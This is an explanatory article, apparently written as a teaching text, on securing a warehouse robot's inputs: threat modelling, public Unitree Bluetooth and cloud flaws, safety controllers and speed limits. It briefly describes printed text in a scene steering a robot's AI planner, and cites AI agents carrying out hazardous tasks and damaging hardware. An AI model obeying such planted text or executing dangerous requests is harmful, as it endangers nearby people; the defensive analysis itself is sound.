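# Securing a Robot's External Inputs and Detecting Unexpected Changes in Its Behaviour

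## How inputs become robot motion, and what designers need to ask

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and moves under the control of software. Early factory robots repeated a path that an engineer had programmed, usually behind a fence, and little outside the machine could change that path. Robots in warehouses, hospitals and homes now take direction from many sources, including workers with tablets, phone apps, cloud scheduling services, suppliers' AI models and software updates. These are all *steering inputs*, meaning anything from outside the robot that can change what it does, now or later. The term also covers the surroundings that the robot's cameras and microphones pick up.

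AI models have increased the kinds of input that can steer a robot. In *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, a survey of attacks and defences, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out that conventional robots took structured goals, sensor readings and calls through fixed interfaces. Robots built on large AI models may also read free-form speech, text in the scene, web pages, their own stored history and messages from other robots. An attacker may therefore be able to change a robot's behaviour by altering information that the model acts on, without breaking into a motor controller.

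So a manufacturer has to find the inputs that steer the robot, and limit or check them, during design. Once robots are in use, it also has to notice when one of those inputs has changed their behaviour.

### An invented fleet

Suppose a manufacturer has built and still maintains 400 warehouse robots. The fleet and all its numbers are made up. Each robot is a wheeled base with one arm. The programs on a robot exchange messages through ROS 2, a widely used set of robot software that runs over a messaging system called DDS. Software that carries messages between programs is called *middleware*. A cloud service, the fleet manager, assigns jobs. It includes a *planner*, a language model that turns a request into a sequence of steps. Technicians carry a tablet that lets them drive a robot by hand or change its settings. The manufacturer sends *over-the-air updates*, which are software, settings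 or model weights delivered to the robot over a network. An outside supplier provides the *vision-language-action model* (VLA), an AI model that runs on the robot's own computer and turns camera images and a written or spoken instruction into robot movements.

### From a request to a turning wheel

A customer buys a kettle. The fleet manager picks robot 217, and the planner splits the job into steps: drive to shelf 14, pick up the box, drive to packing bench 3, put the box down.

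Real systems divide the work in a similar way. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a planner, called the orchestrator, paired with a VLA. When asked to pack a suitcase for London, the planner looks up the travel itinerary and a weather forecast, then sends the VLA short instructions, such as putting the rain jacket in the luggage. The VLA breaks each instruction into movements of a few seconds. The weather page is therefore a steering input, because a different forecast would change which clothes the robot packs. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presents a newer planner. Developers list a VLA or a navigation program as a "tool", and the planner calls whichever one the step needs.

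On robot 217, the driving steps go to navigation software and the picking step goes to the VLA. According to the model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), a VLA takes in text, images and the robot's joint readings, and outputs robot actions as numbers. Those numbers don't include a reason for the movement or a plan that a person could approve.

The motion controller then turns target positions into motor commands. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, the company's own account of its humanoid robot, describes a slow layer that interprets scenes and language, a faster one that sets joint targets 200 times a second, and a bottom layer that commands the motors 1,000 times a second. Figure's *Helix*, which describes the previous version, says the layers are needed because models are either general or fast, but not both. Nobody can approve movements by hand at one motor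 command per millisecond, so any check at this level has to be automatic.

Figure also says that its bottom layer, a neural network with 10 million parameters, replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. When reviewing an update, an engineer can read a changed line of code and get an idea of what it will do, but the team mostly has to run a neural network to learn what a change to its weights does.

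The safety controller runs alongside this whole chain. On robot 217 it is a small separate computer that reads a laser scanner and the emergency-stop button, and it can cut power to the motors regardless of what the planner or the VLA commands. It carries out the robot's *safety functions*, meaning functions such as a protective stop or a speed limit whose failure would raise the risk of injury. Google DeepMind likewise assigns collision avoidance, stability and contact-force limits to low-level safety-critical controllers specific to each robot body. It also advises users of its on-device VLA to add hardware-specific safety mechanisms.

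An AI model can also be used for this job. Hansen and Xu report that their planner halts a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and resumes once the area is clear. But the model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), published the same day, tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work, where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death or injury. A planner that stops for people is still worth having, but a manufacturer that accepts those terms can't count that stop as its safety function.

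Liu and colleagues treat the whole path from input to motion as a loop. The software takes in the user's task, the robot's memory and the raw sensor data, builds a picture of the world from them, reasons about it, forms a plan and issues an action. The action changes the state of the robot and then of the physical world, and the next camera image shows the result. A small error can therefore compound, because an arm that ends up slightly out of position changes both what the camera records and where the next movement starts. A VLA that goes straight from images to actions may never produce its picture of the world, its reasoning or its plan in a form that another program can inspect, which leaves fewer places to put a check.

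### Where everything else gets in

The customer's order is only one of the inputs behind robot 217's movements. The others join the chain at different points.

| Input | Where it enters | What it could change on robot 217 |
|---|---|---|
| Software update | Any program on the robot, including the motion controller | How hard the base brakes, from the next restart onwards |
| New model | The planner or the VLA | How the arm approaches a box, with no line of code altered |
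| Setting | The fleet manager, the tablet or a file on the robot | Top speed, say from 1.0 to 1.8 metres per second |
| Sensor data | The VLA, navigation and the safety controller | Whether the software treats a patch of floor as free |
| Middleware message | Between any two programs | Where the navigation software places the robot on its map |

Updates, models and settings stay in effect after they arrive, so a bad setting spoils every job until somebody finds it, rather than just one job as a bad command does. Finding it can be hard. Cybernews' *Eilik AI robot exposes over 8 million private chats* describes a companion robot whose open cloud settings let a researcher substitute another AI model, reportedly with no sign to the owner.

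Middleware is easy to overlook because it makes no decisions. *Cybersecurity and Embodiment Integrity for Modern Robots* (Giaretta and Loutfi, 2024) explains that ROS lets engineers combine off-the-shelf devices from different makers and swap them later, which makes it harder to reason in advance about the security of the whole system. The original ROS sent its messages as plain text. ROS 2 offers encryption, authentication and access control, but manufacturers have to set them up for their own robots. A *trust boundary* is any place where data passes from a part the designer does not control to a part that acts on it. Robot 217 has trust boundaries at the network connection, the camera lens and the supplier's model file.

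### Safety, security, and robots with nothing broken

*Safety* is protection from failures, and *security* is protection from deliberate interference. A lapse in either can cause the same collision. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a robot fails to detect an obstacle. If its vision software made an ordinary mistake, this is a safety failure. If somebody placed a specially designed pattern in view to cause the mistake, a security failure caused the safety failure.

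The distinction matters because a worn brake fails on one robot, at a time nobody chose, while an attacker who controls the fleet manager can choose the moment and affect all 400 robots at once. Research has focused more on accidental failures. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with cybersecurity.

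The harm an intrusion does depends on which part of the robot it reaches. Giaretta and Loutfi consider a hypothetical robot much like those in the fleet, with four wheels, a camera and an arm. If an attacker switches off the arm, the robot can't finish its job, but it drives as safely as before. If the attacker tampers with the wheel controllers, the robot may hit something, though the camera reduces that risk. On a two-legged robot, just slowing the messages from the balance sensor could make it fall, and a slowdown is harder to spot than a dead sensor. These are thought experiments, but they suggest a sensible order of work for designers, starting with the parts that move the robot's weight.

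A robot can also be dangerous when every part works and nobody has interfered. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds safety rules about how the robot carries out its tasks to existing simulated tests for VLAs, without changing the tasks. Fifteen of the models completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks on average, but broke at least one safety rule in 18–28% of runs. In simulated kitchens, the robot broke a rule in 38–56% of successful runs.

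These percentages count breaches of fairly strict rules in simulated scenes without people, so they are weak evidence of how often anyone would get hurt. The rules cap contact force at 200 newtons, but they also forbid the robot from shifting an object it was not handling by more than 5 millimetres or tilting a carried object by more than 15 degrees. The results do show that task success is a poor guide to safe movement. The model GR00T-N1.7 had a success rate 24.8 percentage points higher than the older OpenVLA-7B but kept to the rules in fewer runs, 72.0% against 77.4%. A manufacturer that replaced OpenVLA-7B with GR00T-N1.7 and looked only at completed tasks would have seen a clear improvement and missed the drop in rule-following.

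Tests on real hardware give some support. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a paper on AI agents in the physical world, cites an evaluation in which a general AI model directly controlled the tool end of a robot arm. The evaluators halted the real-robot tests after unsafe actions damaged hardware. The paper also cites a 2024 simulator experiment with hazardous household tasks, in which the most cautious of nine agents, running on GPT-4, refused only 10% of the tasks that spelled out the hazard in detail. Newer models may well refuse more. But this is a distinct kind of failure, because a diagnostic program will find no fault in a robot that carries out a dangerous request perfectly.

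A robot can also be misled when its sensors work correctly. If someone tapes a printed instruction to shelf 14, the camera may capture every word accurately, but the planner or VLA may mistake the words for an order.

### The questions to ask

A design team for the example fleet would begin by asking what can steer the robot. A complete answer would be much longer than the five rows of the table above, and would include the suppliers and service staff who can alter those inputs.

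The team then asks which of three protections it can apply to each input. To *constrain* is to limit what the robot can do regardless of the input. For example, if the safety controller caps speed at 1.2 metres per second, a setting of 1.8 can't make the robot go faster than that. To *verify* is to check, before acting on an input, where it came from, whether anyone altered it and whether its sender had permission. To *monitor* is to watch inputs and behaviour during operation, and to raise an alarm or stop the robot when they depart from what the team expects. The team can apply all three to a command from the technician's tablet. It can also authenticate a camera, but the scene in front of the camera carries no digital signature, so there the team has to rely on constraints and monitoring.

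Verification depends on cryptographic keys, which are long numbers that usually come in pairs. The manufacturer keeps the private key secret and puts the matching public key in every robot. To sign an update, a program computes a short fingerprint of the file, called a hash, and uses the private key to turn it into a *digital signature*. The robot computes the fingerprint again and uses the public key to check that the signature matches. The check fails if anyone has changed a single byte or signed with a different key. A certificate ties a public key to a name, such as "tablet 6", and carries the signature of an authority that the robot already accepts. Neither a signature nor a certificate determines what the named party is allowed to do. According to Digital Trends' *An unpatched Shark vacuum flaw could put your smart home at risk*, a certificate from one robot vacuum also gave access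 to many others. A signed update can also pass the check and still contain a bug, because a signature shows only where the file came from and that it hasn't been changed.

The team also needs a way to tell when an update, a model or a command has changed what the robot does. Changing one component can affect how another performs. Google DeepMind ran the same VLA under two different planners on eight long tasks. The failure rate was 44.5% with a general-purpose model as planner and 22% with one specialised for robotics. Fewer planning mistakes accounted for most of the drop, but failures in carrying out the movement, which belong to the VLA, also fell from 13% to 9%, even though the VLA hadn't changed. Clearer instructions may explain this, and with eight tasks some of it may be chance. A team that tests only the component it replaced can miss part of the effect, whether good or bad. It needs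 to compare the robot's behaviour with a *baseline*, the recorded behaviour of an approved version of the whole robot.

### What to settle before the first robot ships

Some of the features needed to answer these questions are much cheaper to include in the design than to add to 400 finished machines. If a technician needs three hours to fit a new part on each machine, the fleet needs 1,200 hours of work, not counting the parts or the time out of service.

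A manufacturer can give each robot a unique key, stored in a secure chip on the circuit board that never releases it to other software. Toohey's *How edge AI is changing embedded system security* describes the related idea of a hardware root of trust, a protected component the robot uses to check its software each time it starts. The cheaper alternative to unique keys is to put the same secret on every robot. Fox News' *Robot mower flaw could open your home network* reports a researcher's finding that about 6,000 yard robots shared a single built-in administrator password.

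An independent safety controller needs its own wiring, its own sensors and a connection to the motor power that bypasses the main computer. Adding one later means redesigning the electrical system and repeating the safety assessment. Without one, the AI software has to keep people from harm, so every later change to that software is also a change to the safety system.

Logging mostly takes storage and planning ahead. For robot 217, a useful log would record the software version, the fingerprint of the model file, the settings, each command with its sender, and every protective stop. If an update goes out on Tuesday and the arm starts swinging wider on Thursday, the team will want Monday's records for comparison, and those exist only if logging was already on.

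The robot also needs enough storage for two software versions, so that it can return to the earlier one if the new one doesn't work properly. Getting this wrong matters more with AI models because they are large. A model with three billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes 6 gigabytes, so the old and new versions together take 12. The designer also has to allow for models that don't exist yet. PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Finds Its Next Frontier in 5 Million Factory Robots* notes that from December 2027, makers selling connected products in the EU must supply security updates, generally for at least five years.

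## Finding every input that can steer the robot

A manufacturer can't protect an input that its design team hasn't listed. Engineers know the inputs they built themselves, but a robot also contains other companies' software, radios that came with a circuit board, and ports that only repair staff use. Teams can search systematically either by following data through the robot to look for places where somebody could interfere, or by starting with a dangerous movement and working back to its possible causes.

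### Following the data

Threat modelling means working out in advance how somebody could attack a system. *ROS 2 Robotic Systems Threat Model* (Moulard, Hortala and colleagues, 2019) applies it to robots in general and then to two real ones, a small mobile robot and an industrial arm.

The team starts by listing the robot's actors, assets and entry points. Moulard and colleagues define *actors* as the people and outside systems that interact with the robot, and *assets* as whatever needs protection, such as a user, some disk space or a user's physical safety. *Entry points* are where an actor's data gets in.

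Next the team draws the system, with a box for each program, file store and outside party, and an arrow for each flow of data. A dashed line marks each trust boundary. Wherever an arrow crosses a dashed line, the analysts go through a checklist called STRIDE, after the initials of six kinds of threat. On robot 217, one such arrow carries a new warehouse map from the fleet manager to the navigation software:

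- Spoofing: could another computer pose as the fleet manager and send a map?
- Tampering: could somebody alter the map on the way, or on the robot's disk?
- Repudiation: could a technician who edited the map deny it later, because the robot keeps no record?
- Information disclosure: who else can read the map? In a flaw that GCVE's *CVE-2020-10274* (2020) documents, anyone on the network of a MiR mobile robot could copy its stored indoor maps.
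- Denial of service: if the new map never arrives, does the robot stop, or does it carry on with last month's?
- Elevation of privilege: could a specially made map file give its sender control of other software on the robot?

STRIDE doesn't fit ROS 2 perfectly. RTI, which sells DDS software, explains in *Data Centric Threat Modeling with Surgical Robots* that STRIDE's designers had in mind systems where data goes from one known computer to another. In ROS 2, a program publishes messages on a named channel, and every program subscribed to that channel receives them. The diagram may show one arrow from the camera to the navigation software, but unless the team has set up access control, a newly installed program could publish camera images on the same channel. RTI therefore draws one of its boundaries around the robot's whole messaging network.

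A more basic problem is that analysts check only what they have drawn, so if they leave out the Bluetooth radio, they won't ask the six questions about it. Moulard and colleagues warn that their list of attacks isn't exhaustive, and that a robot protected against all of them may still be insecure.

A catalogue of known threats can help the team find some of the inputs it has missed. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, publishes one called EMB3D for embedded devices, which are computers built into other machines. The team goes through a list of device properties, such as having a debugging port, and looks up the known threats and countermeasures for each property its device has. To check for a debugging port, an engineer has to open the panel, and may find one the team had overlooked. But EMB3D covers embedded devices of every kind, so the team still has to work out what each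 threat would do to a moving arm.

### Working back from a dangerous movement

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find accidents that can happen even when no part has broken. A team using it starts by naming the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the warehouse fleet, one loss is injury to a person, and one hazard is a moving base that can't stop before it reaches somebody.

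The team then draws a diagram of what each component controls. The fleet manager gives jobs to the navigation software, the navigation software sets a speed, and the motion controller drives the wheels. Feedback travels the other way, from the wheel sensors, the camera and the laser scanner. The safety controller can cut the power at any point.

After that, the team takes each control action and considers four ways it could cause the hazard. For the command to brake, they might be:

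1. The navigation software doesn't send the command when a person steps out.
2. It sends the command when braking is itself dangerous, for example on a ramp with a tall load that could topple.
3. It sends the command too late, or in the wrong order with another command.
4. It releases the brakes too soon, while the base is still rolling.

Finally, the team looks for possible causes of each unsafe behaviour. Late braking could come from a slow network, an old map, a dirty lens or a speed setting that no longer suits the brakes. Suppose the speed setting is raised from 1.0 to 1.8 metres per second, and the brakes slow the robot by 1 metre per second every second. The stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the braking rate, so it rises from 0.5 to 1.62 metres, not counting any delay before the brakes act. If the laser scanner triggers a stop when a person is 0.8 metres away,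 the robot stops in time at the old speed but hits the person at the new one.

Nothing has failed in this example. A technician with full permission may have sent the new speed over a secure connection. Analysts who checked only whether the setting was genuine and unaltered would have found nothing wrong.

William Young and Leveson extended the method to security by adding deliberate causes, and called the result STPA-Sec. An attacker could restore an old map, flood the network so that the brake command arrives late, or raise the speed. Because the team already knows which movements are dangerous, it can concentrate on the inputs that could produce them.

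STPA tends to miss inputs that have no role in controlling the robot. A Bluetooth setup service or a chatbot's document folder wouldn't normally appear in the control diagram. But a programming mistake in either one might let an attacker take over the computer that runs the navigation software and send the robot any command.

Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, argues that abstract models can't anticipate flaws like these and that people find them by examining real machines. He took apart a Unitree G1 humanoid robot and cites earlier hands-on work on industrial robot controllers that found hidden access routes and ways to bypass the login. He founded Alias Robotics, which sells robot security, so he has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Still, a team is unlikely to find a forgotten port from a diagram that leaves it out.

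After the two analyses, somebody should inspect an actual robot. *Introducing the Robot Security Framework (RSF)* (Mayoral Vilches, Alzola Kirschgens and colleagues, 2018) provides a checklist for this. Inspectors read the documentation, question the developers and open every door on the robot, starting with those that have no lock. They look for connectors behind removable parts and check whether the ventilation holes are wide enough for someone to reach a port. They then connect to each port to see whether it requires a login, and monitor the data that passes between the robot and its docking station.

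### The inventory for robot 217

Suppose the warehouse robot's manufacturer does all this and finds four things missing from its original drawings: a Bluetooth link for connecting a new robot to Wi-Fi, a service port behind a panel, a cloud service that gives technicians' tablets the keys to the robots, and a help chatbot to which site managers can upload documents. The team adds them to its inventory, where the last column gives the worst result before counting any protection, so that a row doesn't look harmless because of a check that might not work.

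| Input | Who can reach it | What it can change | How fast | Worst physical result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs from the fleet manager | Customers' ordering systems, warehouse staff, cloud staff | Where the robot goes and what it picks up | Seconds | Robot drives into an area where people are working |
| Technician's tablet | Anyone holding an unlocked tablet | Direct driving and most settings | At once | Base or arm hits somebody |
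| Software update | Release staff, or anyone who gets hold of the signing key | Any program on the robot | Next restart | Collisions across all 400 robots |
| Supplier's VLA | The supplier's staff, and anyone who can alter its training data | How the arm moves | Next restart, or months later if the behaviour is hidden | Arm strikes a person beside the shelf |
| Middleware messages | Any program on the robot, and any device on its network if protection is off | Position, speed and joint targets | Milliseconds | Sudden movement at full speed |
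| Wi-Fi setup over Bluetooth | Anyone in radio range, including another robot | Which network the robot joins, or everything if the software has a flaw | Minutes | Attacker drives the robot into somebody |
| Service port | Anyone who can open the panel | Everything on the main computer | Minutes | Attacker drives one robot into somebody |
| Cloud key service | Anyone with an account, if the service doesn't check ownership | Whose commands the robots accept | Seconds | Stranger drives any of the 400 robots |
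| Warehouse map | Site managers and the fleet manager | Where the navigation software expects floor and walls | Next job | Robot drives off a loading dock |
| Speed setting | Technicians and the fleet manager | Speed, and so stopping distance | At once | Robot hits somebody at 1.8 metres per second |
| Safety controller's settings | Anyone with its password and a service laptop | How close a person can get before the robot stops | Next restart | No protective stop |
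| Chatbot uploads | Site managers | The chatbot's answers, or everything if the software has a flaw | Minutes | Attacker drives the robot into somebody |
| Surroundings | Anyone who can place an object or speak nearby | What the VLA and planner treat as present or requested | About a second | Arm reaches for the wrong thing and hits somebody |

Real robots have had flaws in several of the less obvious inputs in the table. GCVE's *CVE-2020-10276* (2020) describes an industrial safety controller whose default password let people switch off safety features. An outdated version of Universal Robots' software let an attacker run commands through a network service port, according to TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot*.

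Even this inventory probably misses some inputs. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes a flaw in Unitree's Go2 robot dog that involved ready-made actions stored in the phone app and a button on the handheld controller. Another team told the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, about Unitree flaws it had exploited through Bluetooth, long-range radio, a video link, the cloud service and the robot's AI agent. The warehouse team should check what its tablets store and whether the robot has any unused radios. The team should also repeat the inventory when a supplier changes a part, since a replacement network card might arrive with Bluetooth switched on.

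### Putting the rows in order

The team can't work on 13 rows at once, so it has to rank them. Alias Robotics' *Threat modeling a ROS 2 robot* uses a scoring system called DREAD, in which analysts rate damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. They usually average the five scores, which can give strange results for robots.

Averaging the scores could rank a menu that lets any passer-by change the language on a robot's screen above a service port through which somebody could make the robot hit a person. The team might score the menu 1 for damage, 10 for reproducibility, 10 for exploitability, 1 for affected users and 10 for discoverability, an average of 6.4. The port might score 10, 9, 3, 1 and 4 in the same order, an average of 5.4.

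It is better to sort the rows by worst physical result first. The team can break ties by putting first the inputs that reach many robots at once, then those that more people can reach, then those that leave less time to react. For example, the service port and the cloud key service could both let a stranger drive a robot into somebody. The cloud service should come first because somebody misusing it could reach the whole fleet from one desk, while an intruder using a laptop at the service port would need more than 33 hours to get through all 400 robots at five minutes each.

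The team shouldn't move a row down the list just because an attack would take rare expertise. Drawing on work on consumer robots, Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cybersecurity AI* that generative AI tools can now automate attacks that used to require deep knowledge of ROS. Mayoral-Vilches's company develops such a tool, so he isn't a neutral judge of how well these tools work. But a robot may stay in service for ten years, and it would be unwise to assume attacks will remain as difficult as they are today.

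### Unitree's Bluetooth setup channel

Two public disclosures about robots from Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer of robot dogs and humanoids, involved an easily forgotten input: the Bluetooth channel a new owner uses to send the robot a Wi-Fi network's name and password. On 20 September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in this channel that they called UniPwn. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reported that it affected the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids.

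Hackaday's *Unitree Humanoid Robot Exploit Looks Like a Bad One* (2025) describes how a stranger within Bluetooth range could take complete control of a robot. The robots used built-in encryption keys, which Makris had already published. They gave access to anyone who sent a fixed word encrypted with those keys. The software then passed the Wi-Fi name and password to the operating system without checking whether they contained anything else.

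INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity agency, lists firmware 1.4.4 for the G1 and H1 and 1.1.8 for the Go2 and B2 in its official record, *CVE-2025-35027* (2025). According to IEEE Spectrum, the researchers first contacted Unitree in May, and the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September, Unitree announced that it had finished most of the fixes and would send them out soon. The announcement, as IEEE Spectrum quotes it, doesn't give a version number for owners to check.

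Eleven months later, researcher Olivier Laflamme published UniBLEed, which describes two flaws in the G1 EDU. One started in the same Bluetooth setup channel. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) explains that a nearby device could request an encrypted package containing the robot's key without pairing first. Only Unitree's cloud service could open the package, but it did so for any logged-in Unitree account, without checking that the account owned the robot. With the key, an attacker could get into the Wi-Fi setup software, where a missing length check let them take full control of the computer that runs the robot's movement.

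The other flaw was in the G1's chatbot, which accepted "knowledge" documents with almost no check on their file names. Someone on the robot's network could place a file where another program would run it. The elevation-of-privilege question from the map example would also apply to this flaw, but only if the team had included chatbot uploads in its diagram.

In 2025 the published keys worked on every affected Unitree robot, whereas by the 2026 disclosure an attacker needed the key for a particular robot. The Bluetooth channel's security therefore depended partly on the cloud service that supplied these keys, and the service gave them out too freely. A team that had listed the Bluetooth radio but not the cloud key service would have missed the problem. People outside Unitree can't tell whether its engineers overlooked these inputs or listed them and thought the protection was good enough.

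Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026), an article in a Russian computer security magazine, lists firmware 1.4.5 to 1.5.2 on hardware revision V1.0 as affected. Laflamme reproduced the flaws on four robots. Unitree added the ownership check to its cloud service in July 2026, before he published. An attacker now needs access to an account tied to the target robot, or a key obtained earlier.

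*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (The Hacker News, 2026), published the day after the disclosure, found no confirmed firmware release that fixed either flaw. In December, *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026) said that Unitree's firmware 1.5.5.0, released on 1 September, reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme hadn't checked this. Nobody has confirmed whether the two flaws affect other Unitree models.

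Official severity scores are a poor substitute for the inventory's last column. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) rates the chatbot flaw 8.7 out of 10, and its *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) rates the Bluetooth flaw 7.7. These base scores measure the effect on data and software, but not whether the robot could injure somebody. Laflamme warns that an attacker could switch off collision detection on a robot weighing about 90 pounds (41 kilograms).

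He also showed that a compromised G1 could attack another over Bluetooth, though The Hacker News reports that Unitree's cloud fix breaks that exact demonstration. He tested the attack on only two robots in one room, so the result can't be used to estimate how far it would spread through a fleet, where walls, distance and different firmware versions could all slow it down. It does show that "who can reach it" has to include other robots. If the 400 warehouse robots charge side by side, the Bluetooth row should rank close to the rows for inputs that reach the whole fleet at once.

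### Outgoing connections that can bring commands back

Robots also send data, known as telemetry, to their manufacturers. The telemetry connection belongs in the inventory because it may carry instructions back to the robot. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) reports that the G1's telemetry connection also coordinated over-the-air updates. The chatbot had a separate link to the cloud, which could carry control messages. The software didn't check the server's certificate on that link, so the robot couldn't tell whether it had reached the right server.

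Ten minutes of telemetry recorded on 9 September 2025 showed that the robot sent a status report of about 4.5 kilobytes to outside servers every 300 seconds without notifying its operator. The reports covered the battery, the robot's orientation, the torque and temperature of every joint, the services it was running and its computer's workload.

The evidence that the G1 sends out sound and pictures is much weaker. The researchers saw audio, video and laser-scan data moving between programs inside the robot, but write that their limited inspection couldn't confirm that any of it left the robot. Mayoral-Vilches's longer report is less careful, and its summary lists audio and visual data among what the robot transmits.

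The researchers also don't explain a large discrepancy in the traffic figures. A report of that size every five minutes averages roughly 0.12 kilobits per second, but they give a rate of about 1.03 megabits per second for the main connection, more than 8,000 times as much. The higher figure may reflect a short burst or some other kind of traffic. A longer recording would help explain the difference.

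The same researchers considered the G1's security the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot, but its stronger protections elsewhere didn't make up for the weak Bluetooth channel.

The team can put robot 217 on a test network for a few days and record every connection it opens. An engineer then has to identify why the robot contacts each destination and what it will accept in reply. Any connection that nobody can explain needs a new row in the table.

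### Checking the inventory against known flaws

Lists of flaws in other companies' robots can also reveal missing rows. On 2 December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, which has links to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a public database of disclosed flaws in robots, drones and the AI software they use. Modern Robotics & A.I. summarised the database's first analysis, which used data up to 16 November. Attackers could exploit the flaws in 897 of the 1,134 assessed records (79.1%) over a network or from nearby. They needed to touch the hardware in only eight.

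Those totals and the 79.1% cover drones and AI software as well as robots. Of the 255 records specific to robots, 167 (65.5%) describe flaws that allow an attack over a network with no login and no action by the user. The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 of the 255, just under half, compared with 90% for AI software. Some of the other robot flaws may have undocumented fixes. The group also judged that 81 of the robot flaws could seriously affect physical safety, but it didn't base this on observed attacks.

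VicOne (2026), which sells security for robots and other AI-controlled machines, helped build the database and has an interest in showing that robots are vulnerable. The records may still be accurate, but disclosed flaws aren't a random sample of all flaws. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree because its robots are available and affordable. An expensive surgical robot may have few entries because fewer people have examined it. Researchers may also find a Bluetooth flaw more worthwhile to publish than one that requires opening the robot.

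The database is unlikely to be complete. Mayoral-Vilches writes that researchers had classified more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in robotic systems by 2020, about four times the number of robot records in the new database, though the two counts may use different definitions. Alias Robotics' *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database* announced an earlier community list that a team could also search. The warehouse team can read the entries for similar robots in both databases and check that its own inventory has a row for each input involved, but it can't use either database to calculate its chance of being attacked.

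## Limiting what any input can make the robot do

Any input in robot 217's inventory can go wrong. A technician can mistype a speed, a supplier can deliver a flawed model, and an intruder can take over the main computer. A good constraint still works in all three cases. Leaving out a radio is much harder to get around than a program that reviews plans, because the program can misjudge a plan. A team should therefore begin with the constraints that depend least on software.

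### Removing an interface

Robot 217 needs Bluetooth only for Wi-Fi setup. Factory staff could do that over a cable instead, and the manufacturer could leave the Bluetooth chip off the circuit board. An attack like the ones on Unitree's Bluetooth setup channel would then be impossible. Turning Bluetooth off in software gives less protection, because a later update or an intruder could turn it back on.

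Removing the radio makes maintenance slower. If a warehouse changes its Wi-Fi password, a technician who spends ten minutes plugging a cable into each robot needs about 67 hours to update the fleet. The manufacturer might accept that for a yearly task, but it couldn't remove the tablet, because technicians use it every day.

The team can also close an input part of the time. Hello Robot's *Server Behaviors*, the documentation for a mobile robot with an arm, describes routines, such as docking with a charger, during which the robot rejects movement commands from outside programs. Robot 217 could ignore driving commands from the tablet unless somebody has turned a key on its body. Someone with a stolen tablet then couldn't use it to drive a robot from the car park.

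### Limiting force and speed in hardware

No command can make a motor produce more torque than its design allows, and a low gear limits how fast a wheel can turn. Lower speed helps a great deal because a robot's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed. If robot 217 weighs 300 kilograms, it has 150 joules at 1 metre per second and 600 at 2.

Safety standards take a robot's strength into account. According to the machine-safety company IBF Solutions, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, which covers industrial robots themselves, has a separate class for very weak robots that pose no significant hazard. Their control systems usually need only performance level b, on a reliability scale from a to e (the highest). Most industrial robots are in the other class and have to meet stricter requirements.

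Stronger robots may touch people if they do so slowly enough. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) gives the speed limit for this kind of contact:

v_max = (F_max / √k) × √(1/m_r + 1/m_h)

Here F_max is the largest permitted contact force, k is the stiffness of the body part, and m_r and m_h are the effective masses of the robot and the body part. With invented values of 150 newtons, 25,000 newtons per metre, 10 kilograms and 40 kilograms respectively, the arm may touch somebody at up to 0.34 metres per second. If it picks up a 10-kilogram box, the limit falls to 0.26 metres per second. An order for a heavier item therefore lowers the safe speed, and a designer who wants one fixed limit has to base it on the heaviest box the arm can lift.

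Low limits also rule out useful work. Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* describes wheeled robots from the company Cobot that move at walking speed and don't have a crushing grip. But a later column in Mint points out that a robot needs force to carry a suitcase. Robot 217 has to lift heavy boxes, so it needs a limit that tightens when somebody comes near.

### An independent safety controller

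On robot 217, the safety controller applies that limit. The controller has its own wiring, so an intruder on the main computer can't alter the scanner's data before it reaches the controller. The main computer may read the controller's status but should not be able to change its settings. To change them, a technician should have to open a panel, turn a physical switch and then test the protective stop before the robot can move again. ISO 10218-2 (ISO, 2025), the standard for complete robot installations, has clauses on setting the parameters of safety functions and on verifying those settings.

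Safety controllers can be very reliable. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites a Siemens emergency-stop design with 0.9 dangerous failures per billion hours in the part that detects the button press and 5 per billion in the part that decides to stop. For 400 robots running day and night, that is about one dangerous failure in 48 years, leaving out the part that cuts the power. But these rates cover only component failures, so the calculated rate stays the same if somebody shrinks the scanner's stop zone, because every component still works.

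Nvidia's Amit Goel told Mint that a humanoid's "safety brain" and "functional brain" need to communicate often and share more context, and Nvidia sells a system that runs the two together. More context could prevent needless stops, for example when the scanner detects a trolley rather than a person. But sharing it also gives an intruder on the main computer more ways to influence the safety computer's decisions. A manufacturer can reduce that risk by letting the shared information make the robot more cautious but never less.

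### How far away a person has to be

The safety controller has to stop the arm before somebody reaches it. Engineers call the minimum gap the *protective separation distance*. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives the formula from ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that share a workspace with people:

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

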